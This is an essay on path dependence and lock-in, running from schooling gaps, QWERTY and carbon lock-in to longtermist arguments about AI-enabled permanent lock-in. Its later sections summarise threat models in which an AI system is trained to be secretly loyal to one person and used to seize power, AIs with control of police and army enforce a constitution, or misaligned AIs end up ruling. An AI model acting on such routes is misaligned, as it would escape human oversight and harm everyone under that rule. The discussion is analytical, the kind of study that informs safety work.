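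Inequality can respond to policy too. The schooling gap between Black and white men born in the American South barely changed for those born between 1880 and 1910, then narrowed sharply between the world wars. From 1914 to 1931, a programme funded by private donations, local contributions and public money built almost 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. Daniel Aaronson and Bhashkar Mazumder found in 2011 that these Rosenwald schools accounted for a sizeable part of the gains. The earlier thirty years without progress therefore did not show that the gap was permanent, since many of the children had lacked a decent school.

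For an unrepairable harm, the only chance is to prevent it, so the priority depends on how likely and how bad it is and how soon the chance will disappear. Once it has happened, money should go to helping the victims, not to attempts at reversal. For an unrepaired harm, what matters is how much damage it does each year and what the repair would cost. If the repair will cost the same later, delaying it for a year saves the interest on that cost, so a government should act now if

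yearly harm > r × cost of repair

where r is the interest rate. Suppose clearing a minefield costs £8 million and would end losses of £1 million a year. At 3%, waiting a year saves £240,000 and costs £1 million, so the government should clear it now. If it can't afford every such repair, it should begin with those that prevent the most harm per pound, with extra weight for harm to poor people. The age of the minefield does not enter the calculation.

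Some harms remain unrepaired because repair would threaten somebody's interests or require a working government. A road to a former mita district is technically easy to build, but its farmers may have less influence than people who want a road elsewhere. Repair can also harm people. Lin's book *When the Bombs Stopped* (2024) shows that unexploded bombs trap small farmers in poverty but also protect them from the predatory practices that appear where land is clear. A clearance programme may therefore need to secure farmers' land rights first.

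A harm can also cause irreversible losses while it remains unrepaired. Suppose better food supplies and clinics could remove the extra stunting that Dell found, in an area where 1,000 children are born each year. With stunting 6 percentage points higher, a ten-year delay would mean about 600 more children growing up stunted, and the programme would come too late for most of them. A ranking by irreversibility would still give the programme low priority, because it might work just as well if it started ten years later.

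## How technologies and infrastructure limit later correction

The former *mita* districts of Peru still have fewer roads, partly because of where large landowners once had influence. Roads, power stations and technical standards can lock people into an early choice long after the reasons for it have gone. Economists disagree about how often such choices were avoidable mistakes.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

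In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur modelled how a lucky start can decide a contest between technologies. Suppose A and B compete to replace an old machine. Half of the buyers value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value them the reverse way. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order and cannot delay their purchase. Each sale of a technology adds 1 to its value for all later buyers, because engineers improve it or more people learn to repair it.

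At first everyone buys their favourite. But someone who prefers B will switch to A if

8 + earlier sales of A > 10 + earlier sales of B

which happens once A is three sales ahead. From then on everyone buys A, and its lead grows with every sale. B can win in the same way.

With these numbers, one technology takes a three-sale lead after an average of nine sales. Each starts with a 50% chance of winning. If the first buyer prefers A, A's chance rises to 67%, and if the second does too, it rises to 83%. An observer who knew every buyer's tastes, but not the order in which buyers would arrive, could not predict the winner.

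Correcting the outcome soon becomes expensive. When A leads by three, the next B-lover gets 1 more from A than from B, so a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade that buyer to choose B. The subsidy needed rises by 1 with each further sale of A, reaching just over 101 after another 100 sales. A subsidy of 5 for B at the start would have guaranteed that B won, but the same subsidy would change nobody's choice if it were introduced once A led by eight.

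Lock-in of this kind occurs only if a technology keeps gaining value with use. If the bonus from earlier sales stopped at 2, B-lovers would never have a reason to switch, and the two technologies would share the market. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydropower gets more expensive once engineers have used the best sites for dams, so an early lead tends to shrink.

### The QWERTY keyboard

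David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the typewriter keyboard as a real example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys to stop his machine's type bars from jamming, and the arms maker Remington began producing it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines without type bars couldn't jam in this way, and some had a more sensible layout, with the letters of most common words in one row.

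Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. Retraining typists was expensive and rearranging a machine's keys was cheap, so between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence included US Navy experiments in the 1940s, in which switching to a layout patented by August Dvorak reportedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

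The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes flaws in the Navy study. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and another 18 on QWERTY, and their speeds rose by 75% and 28% respectively. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's gain from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

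Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at only 2% to 6%. The Navy's Dvorak group trained for 83 hours. If this training made someone 5% faster, they would have to type for 1,660 hours to recover the time, or more than three years at two hours every working day, so most trained typists would be sensible to stay with QWERTY.

Children who have never typed have no other layout to unlearn, however, and a computer can change its layout in a moment. Children still learn QWERTY because other people's keyboards have it. The keyboard therefore illustrates path dependence well, though it is a poor example of a disastrous choice. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) even finds that the national versions of the layout were highly efficient adaptations to local needs.

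### Whether a better alternative was available

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. First-degree path dependence does no harm. For example, a country that drives on the left would find it costly to change, but driving on the right is no better. In second-degree path dependence, people choose as well as they can and later learn that something else would have been better. People might have rebuilt their town around the car in 1930, for example, without knowing about climate change. In third-degree path dependence, people did not adopt a better alternative even though someone knew of it and the cost was acceptable.

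Only the third degree is a failure that better decisions could have prevented, and Liebowitz and Margolis expect it to be rare, because anyone who knows of a better technology can make money from it. In one of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B is the better technology once it has more than thirty users. If each user adds 0.1 to the value of A and 0.3 to the value of B, a company that owned B could pay the first 20 buyers a total of about 63 to choose it. B would then be as good as an unused A, and the next 80 buyers would gain 948 more from B than from A. The company could recover its 63 by charging those buyers more.

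Video recorders are their main example of a market where a later entrant overtook the early leader. Sony launched its Betamax format in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. RCA began selling the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and VHS was ahead within months. Its larger cassette held more tape, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games.

Liebowitz and Margolis are right to ask what people could have done at the time, but their test is very demanding because they count the difficulty of getting everyone to agree as a cost of switching. If that cost is always large enough to excuse a failure to switch, almost any technology that survives looks like the best available. They also argue that well-informed buyers would all choose the better standard. That outcome is stable, but so is one in which everyone chooses the worse standard because they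 expect everyone else to choose it. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, also finds that expectations can make lock-in more likely.

Their solution also requires an owner who can collect the benefits. Sony's rivals could charge for a better video recorder, but a company that makes solar panels cheaper can't charge everyone who suffers less from global warming. Competitors may copy its methods too. Third-degree path dependence is therefore more plausible for pollution than for keyboards.

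A government choosing today should also worry about second-degree mistakes, which may be nobody's fault but harm the people who inherit them just as much. Quasi-option value applies to these cases.

### Carbon lock-in

In 2000 Gregory Unruh coined the term "carbon lock-in" for the way industrial economies become dependent on fossil fuels. The 2026 paper *Synergistic impacts of low-carbon city pilot policy and information consumption pilot policy* divides it into technological, institutional and social lock-in. Engineers have improved fossil technologies for more than a century, laws and markets have developed around them, and people have formed habits that depend on them.

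The simplest source of lock-in is equipment that has already been built. Suppose an existing coal plant spends $30 on fuel and upkeep for each megawatt-hour of electricity. A new coal plant would have to charge $75 to cover construction as well, and new solar power with storage costs $50. Nobody would build a new coal plant at those prices, but the owner of the existing one will keep running it because the construction money is already spent. The plant emits about a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a carbon price above $20 a tonne would make solar cheaper. The old plant's cost advantage lasts only until the plant wears out, and it does not grow with each sale as the advantage in Arthur's model does.

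Networks last longer than the plants they connect. *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when connecting lines use the same one. One company can therefore rarely change gauge alone, but companies can change together, as railways in the American South did in 1886 when they moved the rails on more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days. Replacing a gas network is harder because millions of households own the boilers it supplies.

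Political interests can outlast both technologies and infrastructure. A coal region may have mines, a rail line, a training college and a council that relies on taxes from the local power plant. Its voters have good reason to oppose closing the plant even if the country would gain overall, and they may win exemptions that lead to another generation of plants.

### Emissions that existing equipment will produce

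"Committed emissions" are what existing equipment will emit if people keep using it as usual. The most widely used estimate, from the IPCC's sixth assessment, is about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2018 onwards, with a range of 460 to 890 billion. Planned power stations would add about 190 billion. The estimate is based on yearly emissions multiplied by the remaining years of use, on the assumption that equipment will last as long and be used as heavily as in the past. Tsinghua University has since extended its own plant-by-plant estimates to 2021, according to Energy Foundation China's *Development of Global Energy Infrastructure Emissions Database (GID)* (2023).

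Estimates of committed emissions depend heavily on the assumed lifetime of the plant. Researchers often use about 40 years for a power station, so a ten-year-old coal plant that emits 4 million tonnes a year would have 120 million tonnes committed. If its owner closed it at 25 years old, the figure would be 60 million. Committed emissions are a forecast of what people will emit if nothing changes, and governments can change them.

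Another method counts the emissions from burning the fuel in working and half-built oil fields, gas fields and coal mines. *Existing fossil fuel extraction would warm the world beyond 1.5 °C* put these at 936 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. The two totals should not be added, because much of the coal from those mines will burn in power stations counted by the first method. Oil Change International, which campaigns against fossil fuels, says in *Existing Fossil Fuels Threaten Pollution 7x the 1.5°C Carbon Budget* (2026) that existing extraction projects would emit nearly seven times what the world can still emit while keeping warming to 1.5°C.

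That ratio is so high partly because the budget has shrunk, from 500 billion tonnes in 2021 to 130 billion in 2025 according to Semafor's *Time running out to meet 1.5 degree warming limit* (2025). The 936 billion tonnes are more than seven times the 2025 budget but would have been less than twice the 2021 budget. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the UN Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". How long the breach lasts will depend partly on how long existing plants keep running.

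### Measuring path dependence in energy

Committed emissions measure how much carbon existing equipment may produce but do not show whether one generation of equipment affects the next. Kyle Meng studied this in *Estimating Path Dependence in Energy Transitions* (2016), using differences in how easily American miners could reach coal. Temporary changes in the local coal supply affected the fuel used by two later generations of power stations, and the effect grew over time. Because geology determined where coal was accessible, the result is fairly good evidence that early choices shaped later ones.

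Inventors also tend to build on what they know. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) examined car-industry patents from 80 countries. Companies with more experience of clean technologies, such as electric cars, later invented more of them, while those with a history of making combustion engines kept improving them. But higher fuel prices moved companies towards clean inventions, so policy could change this pattern.

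Evidence about cities is less direct. *Tipping points toward sustainability* cites cross-country comparisons in which the size and layout of buildings, roads and railways predict energy use and emissions per person about as well as national income does. Spread-out cities probably make people drive more, although people who like driving may also vote for more roads.

*Debt, Growth, and the Carbon Lock-In* (2025) proposes dividing a country's cumulative emissions by its cumulative economic output. This ratio is a reasonable measure of past responsibility but a weak measure of lock-in. A country that burned coal for a century and then switched entirely to clean power would keep a high ratio for decades, even though it was no longer locked in.

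### Why the cheapest measure may not come first

*When starting with the most expensive option makes sense* (Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte, 2018) argues that it can be right to begin with an expensive way of cutting emissions while cheaper ones are still available, because replacing buildings, vehicles and power stations takes time. Governments often rank measures by their cost per tonne and start with the cheapest.

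Suppose a country must cut its yearly emissions by 100 million tonnes within 20 years, and has two measures:

| Measure | Cost per tonne | Largest possible cut | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switching power stations to cleaner fuel | £20 | 60 million tonnes a year | Complete after 5 years |
| Renovating homes | £60 | 40 million tonnes a year | Adds 2 million tonnes each year |

The home renovations need all 20 years, so they must start now, while the power stations can wait until year 15. If the country instead finishes the power stations first because they are cheaper, and then turns to homes, it will have cut only 90 million tonnes by the deadline. A target for year five would hide the problem, because the power stations alone would have cut 60 million tonnes by then.

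The answer depends on having a deadline for yearly emissions. Warming depends on total emissions, and delaying the power stations by five years adds 300 million tonnes to that total, while delaying the renovations adds 200 million. If only the total mattered and the country could start just one programme, the cheaper one, the power stations, should come first. In practice the country should usually start both, since the first year of renovations would cost only £120 million.

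*Large emission mitigation potential from sequencing fossil fuel extraction infrastructure retirement* observes that emissions also fall faster if a country first retires the dirtiest sites among those that supply the same energy. If two such mines emit 3 million and 1 million tonnes a year and one has to stay open for another ten years, keeping the cleaner one open avoids 20 million tonnes of emissions.

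### Escaping from fossil fuels

Solar power started far behind coal and gas. Germany, Japan, China and others paid large subsidies to early buyers, and manufacturers learned to make better panels at lower cost. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2024. BloombergNEF, a research company, reports a similar fall in battery prices. This fits Arthur's model, in which a subsidy can shift the market away from an established technology only if it is large enough.

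According to Climate Action Tracker (2025), solar and wind are now the cheapest sources of power, and in 2025 renewables generated more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* that emissions from electricity fell by 0.9% that year. Total carbon dioxide emissions still rose by 0.7%, so the world has only partly escaped fossil fuel lock-in. China, India and Indonesia are still adding coal plants.

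Power plants can close long before they wear out. The Moorburg coal plant in Hamburg opened in 2015 and stopped selling electricity at the end of 2020, after its owner won compensation in a government auction. A calculation that assumed a 40-year life would have overstated its operating life by 35 years. Germany could afford the compensation, but a poorer country with many young plants might need help from abroad.

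The American reversal of climate policy tests how firmly clean energy is established. The Energy Transitions Commission, an international coalition that supports clean energy, counts 21 gigawatts of cancelled clean projects since January 2025 and a 71% increase in new fossil-fuel capacity. Yet the growth of renewables slowed by only 2%. Low costs seem to have protected renewables better than the law did, but they have not prevented new gas plants, which may run for decades after the policy changes again.

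### Making good policies hard to undo

Lock-in can preserve policies that reduce harm, just as it can preserve coal. President Franklin Roosevelt argued that funding pensions with a tax on wages would make workers feel entitled to the money. With those taxes in place, he said, "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program". Governments can also protect policies with constitutional rules, independent agencies or long contracts. Germany, for example, guaranteed many owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, which made investors more willing to build.

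The drawback is that a bad policy becomes equally hard to remove. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of proving good, in which case keeping it is worth 100, and a 20% chance of proving bad, in which case keeping it costs 60. If nobody can repeal it, it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 60 = 68. Under an ordinary law, a later government would repeal the policy if it proved bad, but might also repeal it if it proved good. If the chance of that mistake is 30%, the ordinary law is worth 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56, so entrenchment is better. In general, it is better if

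p × x × G > (1 − p) × L

where p is the chance that the policy is good, x the chance that someone would wrongly repeal it, G the gain from keeping a good policy and L the loss from keeping a bad one. Here x must be above 15%. If the policy had only a 50% chance of being good, x would have to be above 60%.

Governments can preserve more room for later correction by fixing the goal and leaving the method open. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legal target for emissions without prescribing a technology, and allowed ministers to change the target if the science changed. In 2019 they tightened it from an 80% cut to net zero. A law requiring a particular type of power station would have become outdated much sooner. But any later parliament can repeal the Act, because it is an ordinary statute.

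Investment treaties that reassure investors in wind farms may also raise the price of closing coal plants. The German energy company RWE claimed about €1.4 billion from the Netherlands under one such treaty because of the Dutch coal phase-out, though it later dropped the case.

Even rules written into a constitution can fail to bind later governments. In 2016 Brazil amended its constitution to limit the growth of federal spending for 20 years. Its congress made repeated exceptions, including for the pandemic, and replaced the limit in 2023. The amendment gave less certainty than its supporters wanted, but Brazil could still respond to an emergency. It might not be able to do so if AI systems enforced the rules.

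## Arguments and forecasts about permanent lock-in of civilisation

Brazil's congress could replace its spending limit because people had to enforce it, and enough of them had changed their minds. Some writers think advanced AI could remove this safeguard and let a constitution, a ruler or a set of values last for millions of years. Many of them are longtermists, who hold that the effects of our choices on the far future usually matter most. If longtermists are right, a harm's duration may be its most important feature.

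### Why longtermists rank risks by permanence

In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad retells Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse because nobody would ever be born again, whereas the survivors of the first could rebuild over several centuries.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts risks by probability, severity and scope, which runs from one person to every future generation. An existential risk ranks highest in both scope and severity because it threatens the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding any such catastrophe.

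Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) likewise defines an existential catastrophe as the irrevocable loss of humanity's long-term potential. This definition excludes a thousand-year dark age that ended in full recovery, however many people suffered, but it might include a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if everybody survived.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill proposes comparing less drastic changes by multiplying their significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is how much better or worse a change makes the world while it lasts, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the change would not have happened anyway. Suppose a reform adds 10 units of wellbeing a year for 1,000 years, but others would otherwise have introduced it 200 years later. Its contingency is 0.2, so it is worth 10 × 1,000 × 0.2 =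 2,000 units.

### How quickly effects fade

If an effect has a constant yearly chance d of being erased, it lasts 1/d years on average.

| Yearly chance of erasure | Average duration | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 100 years | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 37% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 90% |

A reform stops making a difference when later people repeal it, or once others would have introduced it anyway. If the yearly chance of repeal is 0.2% and the yearly chance that others would have introduced the reform is 0.8%, the reform lasts 500 years on average but makes a difference for only 100.

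A common objection to longtermism is that the effects of nearly everything we do fade too quickly to matter in the distant future. Extinction looks like an exception, because nobody would be left to reverse it. On this view, longtermists should try to prevent extinction and leave other improvements to people who care about the next century.

Even human extinction may not permanently end civilisation in this part of the universe. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill argues that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would one day settle the region. If both chances are exactly 50%, the region would stay empty in only a quarter of cases, so preventing human extinction would mostly change who lives here. If the replacements would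 be as good as us, prevention is worth about 75% less than it would be if the region were otherwise certain to stay empty.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million, allowing for effects that fade over time. The money could fund a public health programme that would add about 10,000 years of healthy life, or it could fund work to reduce the risk of extinction. He assumes, pessimistically, that if everyone worked only on reducing that risk for a thousand years, they would raise humanity's chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. The $1 million buys two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

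If humanity stays on Earth and enjoys 6 billion years of healthy life every year, each later year adds 0.00012 healthy years to the expected benefit. If r is the yearly chance that something erases the difference, the total expected benefit is about 0.00012/r healthy years. This exceeds that of the public health programme only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one in 80 million, which Tarsney finds very demanding.

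If people settle other stars, the threshold is much easier to meet, at about one in 7,400. The number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, so over much of the range, dividing r by ten multiplies the total by about 10,000. The thresholds also depend heavily on the pessimistic starting point. If $1 million could cut the risk by one in ten billion, and the solar system could support 100 times as much wellbeing as today, r could be as high as 0.6% even if people never settled other stars.

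Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. Suppose someone thinks there is only a one-in-1,000 chance that people will settle other stars and, if they do, a one-in-1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. Reducing extinction risk is then worth 47 times as much as the health programme. But nearly all of that value comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, in which the money has only a minuscule chance of making a difference. Tarsney thinks longtermism survives the objection if we simply maximise expected value, but he worries that this reasoning is fanatical, like the reasoning from Ord's infinite values.

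His model gives less support to reforming institutions or values. Later people can undo such reforms more easily than they could undo extinction, or introduce them if we fail, so r is probably higher.

### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad argues that a high risk of extinction makes prevention less valuable, much like the paradox of discounting for extinction. Suppose each century of human life is worth 1 and the risk of extinction in every century is r. Surviving this century is then worth 1/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f lowers the chance of extinction by f × r, so the benefit is

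f × r × (1/r) = f

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. Removing it completely is worth one century, which is a lot but not astronomical.

Making the protection permanent does not help much either. If the risk is 20% a century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century adds only five ninths of a century, because humanity would probably still die out soon. If each century is better than the last, prevention is worth more, but mainly when the risk is low. If value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 of today's centuries when the risk is 20% a century, and about 50,000 when it is 0.2%.

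Prevention is worth more if the danger is temporary. On the "time of perils" view, the risk will fall sharply once people learn to control dangerous technologies. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. Surviving this century is worth an expected 1,000 centuries, so cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 20 centuries. If the risk stays at 20% for ten centuries before falling, the same cut is worth only about 2.8. Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is weak.

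That is a good reason not to assume the danger will pass, but it doesn't justify ignoring the possibility. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls after this century and a 90% chance that it never does, the cut in risk is worth about two centuries, or 20 times as much as in Thorstad's simple model. Relying on this possibility isn't fanatical, because a 10% chance isn't tiny.

In another paper, *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad argues that long-term effects outweigh everything else in fewer decisions than many longtermists suppose. Harris's summary lists three reasons: effects may fade quickly, people may be unable to predict the ones that last, and they may be unaware of their best options. These reasons can apply separately. For example, a law passed today might still affect the world in 10,000 years even if no one can now tell whether it will do good or harm.

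### How AI might make institutions last

MacAskill responds to the fading objection by arguing that past change is a poor guide to the future. He compares societal change to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles. He thinks new technology may remove many of the forces that have kept societies changing.

He takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. Their paper *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) calls a feature of the world locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that time and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. Ord's definition depends on whether key features are almost impossible to change. If a dictator could free the press tomorrow but never will, censorship is locked in under the newer definition, even though it may not be impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues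 admit that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully and is still open to argument.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Suppose a world government with AGI wants its constitution to last. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the text, gives that AI control of the police and army, and stores copies of it in many places. Whenever the AI in use has to interpret the constitution in a new situation, officials can start up an original copy and ask what it would decide. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

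Preserving the information is easier than keeping an AI's goals stable. If each copy of a file has a 1% chance of an error at a given point and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With 11 copies, the chance is below one in a billion. But an AI's goals might still drift as it learned about the world. To counter this, Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often, having them check each other, and taking majority votes. In the extreme, the institution could ban any philosophy that might change its values.

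They also list what has brought down governments in the past, including foreign invasion, the deaths of leaders, new technologies and rebellion. A world government would have no foreign enemies to invade it, and loyal machines would obey orders to fire on a rebelling crowd, which human soldiers sometimes refuse to do.

MacAskill adds several mechanisms. Rulers might live indefinitely, or copy their minds into computers. People might choose the values of their children, or of the AI systems that replace them, and a dictator would then need no secret police because nobody would want to rebel. People might also alter their own minds to make a religious or political belief unshakeable.

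Settling space could preserve an early division of power even without a dictator. The distances between stars may make a star system much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever claims one first could keep it. If governments auctioned star systems, the richest buyers could turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime could become permanent even if it lacked the means to last for ever when it first took power. Suppose its leaders can probably hold on for 10 years, and use that time to secure another 20, then another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

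Whether this works depends on how the regime's risk of failure changes over time. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the regime has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years, but it will eventually fall. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. MacAskill's argument for permanence therefore depends on the risk continuing to shrink. Smarter AI might achieve that, but a regime could also face new dangers as it aged.

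### Arguments and evidence for permanent lock-in

The case for lock-in is mostly that it is possible. *AGI and Lock-in* focuses on feasibility and largely leaves aside how likely anyone is to build an institution capable of it. It also assumes that people will learn to give AI systems reliable goals, which they cannot yet do. If they fail and build powerful systems anyway, AIs may end up ruling, and their rule could last as long. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that lock-in could last millions of years in a civilisation that stays on Earth and accepts stagnation. They are less sure about trillions of years, partly because the civilisation might meet aliens.

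Rulers have often tried to make their values permanent, with mixed results. MacAskill cites the crusade of 1209–1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. This shows that force can destroy a way of life for good. Preserving one is harder, as with Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted 12 years.

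Finnveden and colleagues also report conflicting evidence about how much leaders' deaths destabilise regimes. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing, so immortality alone might do little to stabilise a regime.

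Another argument is that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. But a state that looks permanent may not be. Suppose society has a 0.1% chance each year of entering some stable state and, once there, a 0.01% chance each year of leaving it. It will spend about 91% of its time in stable states, but each will last only 10,000 years on average, and the next may be quite different.

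MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. If the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500. A fall of a third would mean that by 2100 the chance of the good future had moved from 50% to about 79% or 21%, so the outcome would be only partly settled. MacAskill's estimate is a personal judgement, and no data exist to test it.

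### Follow-up work in 2026

MacAskill and Guive Assadi apply these ideas to Bostrom's rule, maxipok, in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They imagine governments forming a strong world government to prevent terrorists from killing everyone with engineered germs. This would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5% worse for ever. If a free future is worth 100 and extinction is worth zero, the expected value of the future is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone following maxipok would still choose the world government, because the rule is only to maximise the chance of avoiding catastrophe.

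The rule would be safe if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this, partly because groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, which would produce many futures of intermediate value. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

One reply is that the most important kinds of lock-in would destroy more than 90% of the future's value, and so count as existential catastrophes. Maxipok would then remain a good guide in most cases. The disagreement is partly about how common middling futures are, which nobody can measure.

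*Here Are The Pathways* tries to make the threat more concrete by sorting the routes to lock-in. For example, someone might train a widely used AI system to be secretly loyal to them, use it to seize power, and then suppress dissent with surveillance. Other routes include war between great powers, the decline of democracy, and a gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over more work. The author calls the taxonomy somewhat arbitrary. A reader objected that concentrated power need not be bad if whoever holds it has good values, and that divided power can also lead to disaster. The author agreed but found the worst outcomes easier to identify than the good ones. The list helps in deciding what to monitor, but it does not show how likely each route is.

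### Whether survival keeps options open

Some longtermists put humanity's survival first for its quasi-option value, since it leaves later generations free to work out what a good future would be and pursue it.

Suppose survival is equally likely to lead to a future worth 100 or one worth −80. If nobody can change course later, survival is worth 10 on average. If people in the bad future would always notice the problem and raise that future's value to zero, survival is worth 50, so the ability to change course adds 40. If they would do so only a quarter of the time, survival is worth 20 and the ability to change course adds only 10.

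The low figure seems more realistic, because the worst futures are the ones whose rulers are least likely to correct them. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Ordinary people might also fail to use the option. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, thinks that even if we survive, the future will probably be only a small fraction as good as it could have been.

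Survival therefore keeps options open only if later decision-makers are able and willing to choose well. Free debate and limits on power help with both. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Such an institution would resemble a climate law that fixes the goal and leaves the method open, except that its goal could also change.

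*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes a benign version of lock-in escape velocity. The country that leads in AI might pause development for one month, then decide it needs another, and so on. A short pause is easier to agree on than a ban of several decades, and each extension could draw on better information.

Readers raised two problems. First, a regime that gains power usually wants to keep it, but people who pause may change their minds about pausing, so it is less clear why short pauses would grow longer. Second, supporters of rapid development might refuse even a one-month pause if they knew the plan was to extend it.

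### Acting now or saving for later

A foundation that cares about the far future could spend its money now or invest it and spend more later. The economist Philip Trammell has argued that some philanthropists should invest for decades or even centuries. If £1 million earns 5% a year after inflation, it grows to £2.65 million in 20 years, and by then the foundation may also know better how to use it.

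Money saved for later is useless if the important decisions have already been made. Tarsney points out that money spent in 500 years can do nothing to prevent a catastrophe in the meantime. Short AI timelines make early spending more urgent. When MacAskill wrote *Persistent Path-Dependence* in August 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI by 2045 at 77%. If AGI would end the foundation's influence, the saved money has only a 23% chance of being useful in 20 years. Its expected value is 0.23 × £2.65 million = £610,000, which is less than £1 million, so the foundation should spend the £1 million now.

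But AGI might arrive without locking anything in for decades. If a pound does as much good later as now, saving is still better than spending now unless AGI would end the foundation's influence in more than about 80% of cases. Short timelines alone are therefore not enough reason to spend now. Investments in AI companies might also grow much faster than 5%, and money could be especially valuable in the last years before a decision. But training researchers and building trust between governments take years, so funding them can't be left to the last minute.

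The foundation could also spend money now on delaying the decisions themselves. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and clauses that force governments to renew major treaties periodically. These measures would be worth having even if AGI came late, because they keep choices open and are fairly easy to reverse.

### Ecosystems, wars and inequality

A longtermist who follows maxipok would treat the loss of an ecosystem, a regional war or lasting inequality mainly as a possible route to a permanent catastrophe. The book chapter *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that researchers look for such routes too narrowly when they study only discrete hazards such as asteroids. Problems that would not destroy civilisation alone may still contribute to its end. For example, failing harvests could worsen a conflict between two nuclear powers.

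Inequality could become permanent if rich families or countries acquired most of space, or if an AI enforced a constitution that excluded some people. A poor group can usually hope for better schools, land reform or a new government, and many past gaps have narrowed. In these scenarios those remedies might disappear, and past rates of recovery would then be a poor guide to the future. War could have a similar effect if it gave a government an excuse to build lasting surveillance.

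The extinction of a species is permanent even without a lock-in of civilisation. Under MacAskill's formula, it has very high persistence, but its significance may be small compared with that of civilisation's fate. A longtermist can therefore count the full loss and still rank it as a low priority.

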